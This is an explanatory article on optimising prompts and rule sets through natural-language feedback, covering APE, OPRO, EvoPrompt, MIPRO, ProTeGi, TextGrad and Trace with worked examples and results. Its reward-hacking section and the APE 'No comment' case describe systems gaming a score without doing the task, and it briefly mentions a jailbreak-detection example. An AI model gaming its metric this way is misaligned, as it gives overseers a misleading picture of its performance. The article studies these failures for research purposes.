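# Optimising prompts and rules with natural-language feedback instead of changing model weights

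## What does it mean to improve a model by rewriting its instructions?

Prompt optimisation is the practice of improving a language model's output by changing the text it receives. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set during training, and on its prompt, the text that a user or an application supplies. Most applications put a system prompt, a standing instruction, before every input. Prompt optimisation changes the prompt, or other text supplied with it, without changing the weights as retraining would.

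People first rewrote prompts by hand, and many still do. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), an early attempt to automate the work, describes prompt writing as trial and error that takes a lot of effort and expertise. In the automated version, a task model performs the task, and an optimiser model reads the results and rewrites the instructions. One language model can fill both roles, but when there are two, the optimiser is often the larger. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, Mitra and Saluja (2026) had a model with 9 billion weights make customer-service decisions while a larger "teacher" model wrote notes for it.

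Many of these systems are agents, which are models that work in several steps and use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as weights plus a "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Either part can be improved. Other researchers call the scaffold a harness. *SIA* (2026) uses the two words interchangeably and includes the code that routes tool calls and extracts answers. Prompts, rules and stored lessons are the parts of the scaffold written in ordinary language.

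### An example with ten messages

Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customer messages into three classes: fault, refund and other. An employee has labelled ten messages with the correct class. Given the prompt "Classify this message", the task model gets six of the ten right. In three of the four errors, a customer reports a fault and asks for money back, and the model answers "fault" when the correct label is "refund". The fourth error is of a different kind.

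A rollout is one run of the task model on one message, together with its score, so one pass over the shop's ten messages takes ten rollouts. A rollout's trace is the written record of the model's reasoning, tool calls, output and any error messages. For the shop, a trace may be a line or two, but for an agent that searches the web and runs code, it can fill many pages. The metric is the rule that turns an output into a score. Here it gives 1 for the correct label and 0 for anything else, and the prompt's average score is 0.6.

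### The formal problem

Write M for the task model, p for the text under revision, x for an input, y for the correct answer and μ for the metric. M(p, x) is the output that the model produces when it receives p and x together. The problem is to find

p* = arg max over p of E[ μ( M(p, x), y ) ], with the weights of M fixed and at most B rollouts.

E is the expected value, an average over the task's possible inputs and the randomness in the model's output. The limit B is needed because rollouts take time and money. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start from a more general version in which both the prompts and the weights may change, so that they can compare prompt optimisers with methods that train the weights. Holding the weights fixed gives the problem above. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) instead formulates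 the problem as minimising an expected loss. When every answer is either right or wrong, both versions amount to maximising accuracy.

Nobody can compute the expected value exactly, because the shop has only ten of the messages it will ever receive. Researchers instead estimate it on a validation set, the examples they use to choose between candidate prompts, and keep a separate test set for the final estimate. Ten messages are too few for a reliable estimate. If a prompt's true accuracy is 60%, its measured accuracy on ten random messages has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so another prompt that gets seven right may be no better. With a hundred messages, the standard error falls to about 5 points.

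A second difficulty is that the words in a prompt can't be adjusted by small amounts. Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, then shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. A prompt optimiser instead has to propose whole new texts and try them.

### Scores and language feedback

Language feedback is a written account of what went wrong or right, which the optimiser can use when it proposes a new text. A score of 0.6 shows that the shop's prompt is mediocre, but not what to change. Language feedback can identify the problem, such as "three of the errors are messages that report a fault and ask for money back; these belong under refund". Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, give the example of a critic who calls a summary mostly accurate but complains that it leaves out the main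 character's motivation, so the writer knows what is missing.

Xu and colleagues also worked out how much the extra information can help. In their example, a learner must find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, choosing each step from S possibilities. They measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the longest run of attempts in which each attempt can still leave the learner uncertain about the next one's reward. The table shows how this dimension grows under four kinds of feedback. The last column gives its value for S = 10 and L = 4, ignoring constant factors.

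| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows as | S = 10, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is correct | S to the power L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 40 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 4 |
| The whole correct chain | a constant | 1 |

In the first row of the table, the feedback is only a score. The theory assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback, that the truth is among the hypotheses it considers, and that the feedback is unbiased, though it may be noisy. If the feedback is random text, the measure becomes infinite. These assumptions may not hold when a language model critiques its own mistakes, so the table shows what good feedback can save but not how good the feedback usually is.

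Much of this information already exists but goes unused. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a compiler prints an error message before the metric records a zero. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) similarly notes that models acting as judges reason in words about an answer, but the training procedure typically keeps only the score.

### The common loop

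Most of the methods repeat five steps, which look like this for the shop:

1. Run. The task model classifies the messages with the current prompt.
2. Score. The metric compares each output with the correct label.
3. Criticise. The optimiser model reads the errors and writes down what they have in common.
4. Rewrite. It proposes a new prompt, perhaps "Classify this message as fault, refund or other. If the customer reports a fault and asks for money back, answer refund."
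5. Select. The new prompt runs on validation messages and replaces the old one if it scores higher.

If the new sentence fixes the three similar errors and breaks nothing, the prompt gets nine of the original ten messages right. That score is inflated because the optimiser wrote the sentence after reading those messages, so prompts are selected by their scores on other messages.

The 2023 method already worked this way. A model described the flaws of the current prompt on a small batch of examples, then edited the prompt to remove them. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a recent, ordinary version. It used 100, 200 or 300 examples, half for finding errors and half for choosing between prompts. In each round, the optimiser received the current prompt with the failed examples and wrote several variants. The variant that did best on the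 second half of the examples went forward, for at most three rounds. The chosen prompt then ran on a separate test set. Some methods leave out the criticism and use only scores.

Criticism and selection can each produce a gain, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Mitra and Saluja separated them by running the loop twice, once showing the note writer the agent's failures and once showing it a fixed sentence instead. On 2,997 generated customer-service decisions, the agent scored 70.3% with no notes, 76.8% with notes from the blind loop and 80.9% with notes from the loop that saw the failures. The blind loop therefore achieved about 60% of the improvement without seeing any failures. However, both note writers had the target rules in their task description, and the blind loop made its whole gain on the one task whose rule that description stated.

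### Three kinds of text

The simplest thing to optimise is a single prompt, which the optimiser rewrites as a whole. Agrawal and colleagues show a prompt before and after optimisation, from a system that answers questions by searching in two stages. The original was a one-line instruction to write the second search query, given the question and a summary of what the first search found. The optimised prompt is about a page long. It includes instructions to look for what the first search missed and to avoid paraphrasing the question, along with worked examples, such as searching for the population of a whole region when the summary covers only one parish.

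A rule set is a list of statements that people can test, edit or remove individually. The shop's rule about faults and refunds could be one entry. Mitra and Saluja's teacher wrote its notes this way, as short lessons of the form "WHEN situation THEN action". Ren and colleagues describe another example, MAPS, which derives general rules from failures in writing software tests, checks them, and inserts them into the prompt.

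The third kind is a file of lessons that grows as the agent works, often called a playbook or memory. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) compares two designs. In ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), a model reads the record of each task, adds new lessons without ever deleting any, and places the whole file in the prompt for later tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its entire file after each batch of tasks. According to the paper, any such file must make average success higher than it is with no lessons.

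### How reinforcement learning uses the same scores

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which uses scores to change the weights. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model produces a group of answers and a scorer rates each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the others in the group.

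For one of the shop's difficult messages, the model might sample four labels: refund, fault, fault, fault. Only "refund" is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO then adjusts the weights to make "refund" more probable and "fault" less probable. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalises drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. If all four labels had been "fault", every score would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the message.

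In this basic form, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so the sound steps in an answer that went wrong at the end are scored the same as the mistake. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step, but it still provides only numbers, without an explanation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often needs many more samples per question than older algorithms because an answer's value depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers for each.

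### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning and prompt optimisation both try to raise a score that is only a stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking means raising that score by exploiting a flaw in the metric instead of doing what was wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward, and shows that this condition rarely holds. Over the set of all stochastic policies (all ways of behaving, including those that act partly at random), it holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide.

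None of that requires changing the weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) applies the idea to revised text as well as to trained weights and output selection. Suppose the shop's metric gave a point whenever the correct label appeared anywhere in the output. The prompt "Always answer: fault, refund, other" would score ten out of ten without sorting any messages. A person reading that prompt would notice the trick, but the same paper says people must also test the model's behaviour after inspecting the text.

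### Why people use these methods

Customers often have to improve a model by rewriting its prompt because they cannot change its weights. The companies behind many of the most powerful models offer access only through an interface that accepts and returns text. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) gives this restriction as a reason for the whole line of research.

Data and cost also matter. A shop may have a few hundred labelled messages and no way to score a hundred thousand attempts. Agrawal and colleagues say reinforcement learning usually needs tens of thousands of rollouts for a new task, and note that some applications call expensive tools in every rollout. In their tests, their optimiser, GEPA, needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

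Ren and colleagues describe updates to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse than updates to the weights, and free of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities that retraining can cause. In their view, though, a model absorbs what it learns through weight updates and can apply it across many tasks, whereas text changes tend to depend more on their context. People can also read the text, which nobody can do with a table of weights.

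## How can a model search for better prompts from scores alone?

Some prompt optimisers skip the criticism step of the common loop. The optimiser model sees earlier prompts, usually with their scores and often with a few labelled examples of the task, and uses these to write new prompts. The best-known methods of this kind appeared between 2022 and 2024. Their published scores are out of date because they come from models that newer ones have since surpassed, but later optimisers still use many of the same techniques.

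### Proposing instructions from examples

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) starts from labelled examples and has a model guess the instruction behind them. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, describe four steps:

1. Propose. The optimiser model reads a few inputs with their correct outputs and writes an instruction that could have produced them. By default it writes 50.
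2. Score. The task model tries every instruction on a small random set of training examples.
3. Filter. The instructions with the best scores go on to fresh examples, and the rest drop out. Most of the rollouts therefore go to promising candidates.
4. Resample. The optimiser writes variants of the survivors with the same meaning, and scoring starts again.

Filtering matters because many proposals are poor. On one of the harder tasks, half of the best model's instructions were off-topic. Resampling mattered much less. The quality of the candidates levelled off after three rounds and the top instruction tended to stay the same, so Zhou and colleagues made this fourth step optional.

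APE was tested on 24 short language tasks, such as forming plurals and finding rhymes, with a 175-billion-weight version of InstructGPT. The interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) was 0.810 with APE's instructions and 0.749 with instructions written by people.

APE also searched for a better opening phrase for answers to maths problems, where "Let's think step by step" was already known to help. The best one it found began "Let's work this out in a step by step way". It raised InstructGPT's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, from 40.7% to 43.0%. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, later tested both phrases on Google's PaLM 2-L, where the APE phrase scored 58.8% and the older one 71.8%. A prompt that improves on another for one model can therefore do much worse than it on a different model.

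### Writing the next prompt from a scored list

Yang and colleagues' own method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), gives the optimiser model a meta-prompt containing the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, sorted from lowest to highest. The meta-prompt also contains three labelled training examples and a request for a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. In each round, OPRO runs the optimiser on this meta-prompt eight times to generate eight new prompts. It then tests the task model with each one and adds the prompts and their scores to the list before the next round.

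Yang and colleagues got better results when they sorted the list in the meta-prompt from lowest to highest score than when they used descending or random order, perhaps because models tend to imitate whatever comes last in their input. Results got worse when they removed the scores and kept only the order, and also when they removed the examples.

In OPRO's best-known result, the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" scored 80.2% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step". The gain was smaller on text-bison, another Google model, where OPRO scored 68.5%, compared with 65.6% for the best earlier prompt.

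The search tested each prompt on about 260 problems, so the default 200 rounds of eight prompts would take more than 400,000 rollouts. That is well above the tens of thousands that Agrawal and colleagues give for reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came early, though. A prompt from the sixth round, "Let's do the math!", already scored 78.2% on the training problems, after roughly 12,500 rollouts.

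Repeated rounds helped OPRO far more than they helped APE. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 prompts at once, with no history beyond the starting prompt, none beat the starting prompt's 60.8% on the test set. OPRO's repeated rounds found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. One likely reason OPRO gained more than APE is that its optimiser can compare many prompts and their scores, while APE's resampling step paraphrases one prompt at a time. This explanation is a guess, because the two papers used different models and mostly different tasks.

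### One round on the customer messages

Suppose the shop uses OPRO to improve its prompt. The list so far contains "What is this message about?" with a score of 40, "Label this message" with 50, and "Classify this message" with 60. The meta-prompt shows them in that order, followed by three of the ten messages with their correct labels. One of these might be "The kettle leaks and I want my money back", labelled refund.

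The optimiser writes eight prompts, and the task model runs each on all ten messages, which takes 80 rollouts. Four of the eight might do as follows:

| New prompt | Correct out of ten | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Sort this message" | 5 | 50 |
| "Classify this customer message carefully" | 6 | 60 |
| "Classify this message as fault, refund or other" | 6 | 60 |
| "Classify this message by what the customer wants the shop to do" | 8 | 80 |

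The last prompt goes to the end of the list, and the optimiser will probably write variations on it in the next round. Suppose the new prompt fixed the three refund errors but misclassified one message that the old prompt had classified correctly. The optimiser receives only the two scores, 60 and 80, which don't show that one more sentence could fix the new error and keep the gain.

The score of 80 could also be luck. If all eight new prompts had a true accuracy of 60%, and their scores were independent, the chance that at least one got eight or more messages right would be about 77%. Yang and colleagues often found training accuracies 5% to 20% higher than test accuracies. They still didn't use a validation set by default, because validation and training accuracy rose and fell together in their trials.

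### Mutation and crossover

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, changes some of them (mutation), combines others (crossover) and retains the best. Traditional versions alter each element of a candidate separately, which would soon turn a sentence into nonsense. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) built two versions of *EvoPrompt*, in which a language model makes the changes instead, so the results stay readable.

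The genetic version picks two parent prompts at random, and a prompt's chance of selection is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The shop's three original prompts, with scores of 40, 50 and 60, would have probabilities of 27%, 33% and 40%. The model merges the two parents and then rewrites part of the result. Once there are N new prompts alongside the N old ones, the algorithm keeps the best N of the combined set.

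The other version of EvoPrompt imitates differential evolution, an algorithm for lists of numbers. Its central formula, y = a + F(b − c), adds a scaled difference between two candidates, b and c, to a third, a. In EvoPrompt, the model finds the passages where two prompts differ, rewrites them and combines them with the best prompt so far. It then crosses the result with an existing prompt, and the new prompt replaces the existing one if it scores higher. The model doesn't change the passages that the two prompts share, because passages shared by surviving prompts probably help. On a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, rewriting only the differing passages gave 75.55% accuracy, compared with 69.87% when the model could rewrite everything.

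Guo and colleagues tested EvoPrompt on seven classification datasets with Alpaca-7b, a model with 7 billion weights. The differential version averaged 77.05%. They report an average of 71.07% for prompts written by people, but the seven scores they list for those prompts average only 69.7%. Most of the gain came from two datasets. On the subjectivity task, the hand-written prompt scored 49.75%, no better than random guessing, which left a lot of room to improve. On three of the four sentiment datasets, the gain was 1.5 points or less. With GPT-3.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the differential version gained 3.5 points on average and 25 at most.

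EvoPrompt needs decent starting prompts because its optimiser never sees examples of the task. When Yang and colleagues, who developed a rival method, ran it on GSM8K starting from two generic sentences, both versions made the prompts worse. This was a hard test, since EvoPrompt's developers, Guo and colleagues, normally start with a larger population that includes hand-written prompts.

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, go a step further and evolve the instructions for making mutations as well. Let P be a task prompt, M a mutation instruction such as "Make a variant of the prompt", and H a fixed request to improve M. With + for joining texts, the two kinds of change are

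P′ = LLM(M + P) and M′ = LLM(H + M).

Each of the population's 50 members carries its own mutation instruction, so an instruction that produces good prompts tends to survive with those prompts. Members compete in pairs on 100 random training questions, and a mutated copy of the winner replaces the loser. A run usually lasts 20 to 30 generations.

Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, ahead of OPRO's 80.2%. Fernando and colleagues attribute this to a one-word prompt, "SOLUTION", but do not explain why that word would work better than a sentence of advice. On a hate-speech task, the method evolved two long prompts that scored 89%, compared with 80% for a simple hand-written one.

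The two Google DeepMind teams disagree about whether the optimiser can use scores. In early experiments, Fernando and colleagues found that their model did not use the scores and just copied prompts from the list. One of Promptbreeder's nine mutation methods therefore lists prompts in random order without scores. Another lists them from worst to best but tells the model they run from best to worst, which makes it less likely to copy the last one. Yang and colleagues have the better evidence, because they repeated their comparison with and without scores three times and found that scores helped.

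### Pipelines with several steps

Many applications chain several model calls together. The shop might use one call to summarise a long message and another to classify the summary. The metric covers only the final label, so a wrong answer could be the fault of either prompt. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, call this the credit assignment problem. Their optimiser, MIPRO, which has since become MIPROv2, handles it by separating the writing of prompts from the choice between them:

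1. It runs the pipeline on training inputs. Whenever the final output scores well, it saves the input and output of every step as a worked example for that step.
2. A model reads a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of the worked examples, then writes several candidate instructions for each step.
3. A search looks for the best combination of instructions and worked examples.

Even a small pipeline has too many combinations of instructions and examples to test them all. If it has two steps, with ten candidate instructions and ten candidate sets of examples for each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. MIPRO uses a Bayesian surrogate model, a statistical model that estimates an untried combination's score from the scores of those already tried. It picks a promising combination, runs it on a small batch of training data and updates its estimates. From time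 to time, it takes the combination with the best average score so far and runs it on the full training set. At the end, it returns the combination that scored highest in these full runs.

The surrogate can only choose from what the model wrote at the start. If none of the ten instructions contains the shop's rule about faults and refunds, the search cannot add it, a limitation that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge. With Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, MIPRO beat the other optimisers they tried on five of seven pipelines, by as much as 13% in accuracy.

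### Instructions or worked examples?

MIPRO optimises both instructions and worked examples, and researchers disagree about which contributes more. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that good examples were often essential for the largest gains. Instructions mattered more for tasks with conditional rules, and optimising both generally worked best. The shop's refund rule is conditional, and an instruction can state it in one sentence instead of leaving the model to infer it from a few labelled messages.

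*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan and colleagues, 2024) also favoured examples over instructions. Agrawal and colleagues report that the reverse is true for newer models, and that GEPA, which rewrites only instructions, outscored MIPROv2. GEPA is their own method, so they have a stake in this result, but it is plausible that examples matter less as models get better at following instructions.

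Even with the older models, the effect of adding worked examples varied by task. Adding them to Promptbreeder's prompts raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.2% on StrategyQA, a test of commonsense reasoning, but lowered it slightly on GSM8K, from 83.9% to 83.5%. Zhou and colleagues found that examples hurt performance on three of their 24 tasks, including rhymes. Instructions and examples also aren't fully separate, since the page-long GEPA prompt described earlier has worked examples inside its instructions.

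### What a bare score leaves out

The gaps between scores can be hard to explain. With PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but a sentence combining the two ideas scored 49.4%. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which examines small models as optimisers, gives a sample history in which "The answer is" scores 51 and "The number asked for is" scores 39. A list of prompts and scores doesn't show why one prompt did better, and if the optimiser invents a reason, it may base its next prompts on it.

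An average score also doesn't show which examples a prompt gets right. Two prompts that each classify six of the shop's messages correctly might fail on the same four or on different ones. If they fail on different ones, combining the prompts could help. The optimiser also may not detect when a high score comes from useless behaviour. When Zhou and colleagues used APE to make answers more truthful, some of the instructions it produced scored very well because the model replied "No comment".

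Yang and colleagues tried putting examples that went wrong into OPRO's meta-prompt in place of random ones, and the results were about the same. They concluded that the errors alone did not show what had caused them. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) compares OPRO's meta-prompt with that of another optimiser, PE2. PE2 adds a step in which the optimiser reads the wrong answers next to the correct ones and must give a reason why the prompt could have led to the errors.

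Evolutionary methods have added similar steps. In ReflectivePrompt, by Zhuravlev, Khairullin and colleagues (2025), a model writes hints about how to improve the current parent prompts before combining them, and accumulates advice over the whole run to guide mutation. With the small model t-lite, its average F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) on classification tasks from BIG-Bench Hard was 6.59% higher than that of the best earlier evolutionary method. With the larger gemma3-27b, it was only 0.96% higher. The short-term hints are based solely on the current population of prompts, so they too can miss what went wrong in a particular answer.

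Newer optimisers that read the rollouts have largely replaced score-only search. GEPA is one, and *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents another, which trains the weights at the same time. In its mutation step, a model reads the best prompt's rollouts and their scores, writes down lessons and uses them to edit the prompt. In its crossover step, the model receives a table of how each prompt did on each problem, so that it can combine prompts with different strengths.

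## What are textual gradients, and do they behave like gradients?

A textual gradient is a written critique that describes how a prompt should change. The name compares the critique to the numerical gradient used to train a neural network. It goes back to ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients), the 2023 method from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. Later methods extended the comparison to whole pipelines of model calls. However, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reported that critiques often do not behave as the comparison predicts.

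### Gradients and the chain rule

A gradient measures how much an error would change if a weight changed slightly. Take a model with a single weight, w = 2, that multiplies its input by w. For an input of 3, its prediction ŷ is 6. If the correct answer is 10, the squared error is L = (6 − 10)² = 16. The weight affects the error only through the prediction, so the chain rule multiplies the two effects together:

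∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂ŷ × ∂ŷ/∂w = 2(6 − 10) × 3 = −24.

The minus sign means the error falls as w rises. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weight. With a step size α of 0.01, w becomes 2 + 0.24 = 2.24, the prediction rises to 6.72 and the squared error falls to about 10.8. In a network with many layers, backpropagation computes each weight's gradient by applying the chain rule from the last layer to the first.

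### Three calls to a language model

A textual-gradient method replaces this arithmetic with calls to a language model. The prompt p takes the place of the weight, and L becomes a written evaluation, such as "Message: The kettle leaks and I want my money back. Answer given: fault. Correct answer: refund." The table shows the three calls on the shop's messages, next to the corresponding calculations.

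| Call to the optimiser model | Numerical counterpart | What it writes for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the output: how should the answers change to get a better evaluation? | ∂L/∂ŷ | "Three of these answers should be refund, because the customer asks for money back." |
| Feedback on the prompt: how should the prompt change so that the answers improve in this way? | ∂L/∂p = ∂L/∂ŷ × ∂ŷ/∂p | "Label requests for money back as refund, even if a fault is reported." |
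| Rewrite: apply this feedback to the prompt. | p′ = p − α ∂L/∂p | "Classify this message as fault, refund or other. Label requests for money back as refund, even if a fault is reported." |

The new prompt fixes the three refund errors, but it mislabels "Please repair my kettle, or I'll want my money back", which the employee labelled fault and the old prompt got right. The number of correct answers therefore rises from six to eight out of ten.

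The lost answer shows one difference between textual and numerical gradients. A small enough step against a nonzero numerical gradient always lowers the total error on the examples used to compute it. A critique doesn't guarantee an improvement, and the rewrite could have broken more answers than it fixed. The step size α also has no real counterpart, because the optimiser model decides how much of the prompt to change.

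### ProTeGi: critiques and beam search

ProTeGi combines the first two calls into one. The optimiser model reads the current prompt with four errors at a time and gives four reasons why the prompt could have led to them. In a second call, it rewrites the prompt once for each reason to fix the problem, and in a third, it writes two paraphrases of each rewrite. One group of four errors produces 4 × (1 + 2) = 12 candidate prompts. Each reason describes a fault, so the rewrite has to move the prompt in the opposite direction, which corresponds to the minus sign in gradient descent.

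ProTeGi's outer loop is a beam search, which keeps several good candidates after each round instead of one. ProTeGi keeps four prompts and generates the next set from all of them. On detecting jailbreaks (messages that try to make a model break its own rules), beam search scored an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for a single round of proposals with the same number of rollouts. On detecting fake news, beam search scored 0.67 and the single round scored 0.63.

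To save rollouts, ProTeGi treats the choice between candidates as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines in few plays. One version always tests the prompt with the highest value of

Q + c√(log t / N),

where Q is the prompt's estimated score so far, N is the number of rollouts already spent on it, t counts the selection steps and c sets how much the search favours exploration. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so a promising newcomer gets a chance. With 50 rollouts per prompt, this rule scored 0.85 on jailbreak detection, and spreading the rollouts evenly scored 0.77.

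The critiques themselves added less than these figures might suggest. ProTeGi's developers at Microsoft compared it with a search that only paraphrased prompts, as APE's resampling step does. Over 12 runs of each, ProTeGi was more accurate than paraphrasing at detecting jailbreaks (81% against 76%), fake news (64% against 62%), sarcasm (87% against 86%) and hate speech (95% against 94%).

Some critiques were misleading. In one error, a user asked for common child grooming techniques "for my school project", and the task model failed to recognise a jailbreak. The critique was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks. The rewritten prompt then asked whether a message was related to child grooming instead of whether it was a jailbreak. Test scores peaked after about three rounds on all four datasets.

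### TextGrad: critiques that travel backwards

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to systems with many steps. *Nature* published a version of it in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*.

TextGrad represents a system as a graph. Each node is a piece of text, such as a prompt, a question or an intermediate answer, and the links are calls to models or tools. To criticise a text v, TextGrad looks at every later text w that depends on it:

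feedback on v = all the critiques LLM(v, w, feedback on w), collected together.

In the shop's pipeline of a summariser and a classifier, suppose a customer asks for money back, the summary leaves this out, and the classifier outputs the label "fault". The critique of the label leads to a critique of the summary ("keep any request for money"), which leads to a critique of the summariser's prompt. This directly addresses the credit assignment problem that MIPRO handles by trying combinations. It needs at most one extra model call per link in each round.

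Yuksekgonul and colleagues borrowed other techniques from numerical training. Ordinary training adds up the gradients from a batch of examples, while TextGrad joins the critiques into one longer text. Momentum in numerical training carries part of the previous steps into the next one. To imitate this, TextGrad can give the optimiser model earlier versions of the text.

The text under revision can also be a single answer. Two of the best-known results come from revising answers, so they produced no reusable prompt. GPT-4o's score on a benchmark of difficult science questions rose from 51% to 55% when it revised its own solutions. On hard programming problems, it solved 36% with revision, compared with 23% on a first attempt and 31% with Reflexion, an earlier method in which the model reflects on its failed tests. In an example from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, revising the prompt raised accuracy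 on a counting task from 77.8% to 91.9%. The new prompt is longer and tells the model to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and check the total.

*How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2025) applied the same procedure to knowledge written by experts. For predicting the severity of car crashes, the experts supplied causal statements, for example that a high blood alcohol level makes a fatal crash more likely. The optimiser passed critiques back to these statements as well as to the prompts, so it could correct both. Across three tasks, F1 scores were 7.32% to 12.61% higher than with the strongest earlier method.

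### Trace: sending back the record instead

Each critique in TextGrad depends on the one before it, so a mistake in the first can spread through the rest. Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024), in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, avoid the chain of critiques by sending back the record of what the system computed. In each round, the optimiser chooses parameters θ, which may be prompts, code or numerical settings, and receives a pair

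τ = (f, g).

Here f is the feedback on the final output, which can be a score, a comment or an error message, and g is the graph of the steps that led to that output. The Trace software library cuts g down to the steps that connect the parameters to the output. Its optimiser, OptoPrime, gives these steps to a language model as a short program with all its values filled in and prompts it to suggest better parameters.

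For an ordinary neural network, Trace's record contains everything that backpropagation needs. However, the record grows with the number of steps, while backpropagation sends back a fixed number of values at each layer.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrated the method on Battleship. They wrote two empty functions, one to analyse the board and one to choose a target, each with only a brief description. The feedback was whether a shot had hit a ship, or an error message if the code crashed. OptoPrime filled in both functions and improved them over the rounds, and play also improved on new boards. On BIG-Bench Hard, OptoPrime reached 10% higher accuracy than the built-in optimiser of DSPy, a library for building pipelines of model calls, when both optimised the same DSPy program.

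### The wrong-label experiments

Numerical training depends on correct answers. If somebody had recorded the correct answer in the one-weight example as 2 instead of 10, the first factor in the chain rule would change from −8 to +8, and training would push the weight down instead of up. Melcer and colleagues reasoned that if critiques work like gradients, training on deliberately wrong answers should ruin the resulting prompts.

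They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout, on three sets of problems:

- GPQA Diamond has 198 expert-level science questions.
- Web of Lies, from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, asks which of several people are telling the truth, given what they say about one another. A person's status is sometimes impossible to determine.
- Multistep Arithmetic, from the same benchmark, requires calculations with newly invented operators.

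Each run started from a simple prompt, such as a request to answer the multiple-choice question, and had ten rounds of three training questions each. For the wrong-label runs, Melcer and colleagues changed the GPQA answer to the next option, drew a random answer for Web of Lies, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the answer in Multistep Arithmetic. The same question always got the same altered answer. In other runs, they left out the correct answer or replaced the chain of three calls with a single call that read the evaluation and wrote the new prompt.

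They ran each condition 30 times without validation, so every rewrite replaced the old prompt. They also ran each condition five times with a validation set. In those runs, the optimiser wrote three prompts per round, and the best one replaced the old prompt only if it scored higher. The table gives p-values for the runs without validation. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two conditions were equivalent.

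| Comparison (30 runs each) | GPQA Diamond | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic | Significant if below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers do worse than correct ones, three calls | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.0125 |
| Wrong answers do worse than correct ones, one call | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.0125 |
| Missing answers do worse than correct ones, three calls | 0.95 | 0.00006 | 0.056 | 0.0125 |
| Missing answers do worse than correct ones, one call | 0.87 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.0125 |
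| Three calls and one call differ | 0.33 | 0.0035 | 0.029 | 0.025 |

Wrong answers did not significantly reduce performance on any task but, surprisingly, leaving answers out hurt performance on Web of Lies. This may be because even a random answer shows the optimiser what kind of answer the task calls for.

The single rewrite usually did about as well as the three-call chain, but the chain did better on one task, Web of Lies. The single rewrite may have done better on Multistep Arithmetic, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

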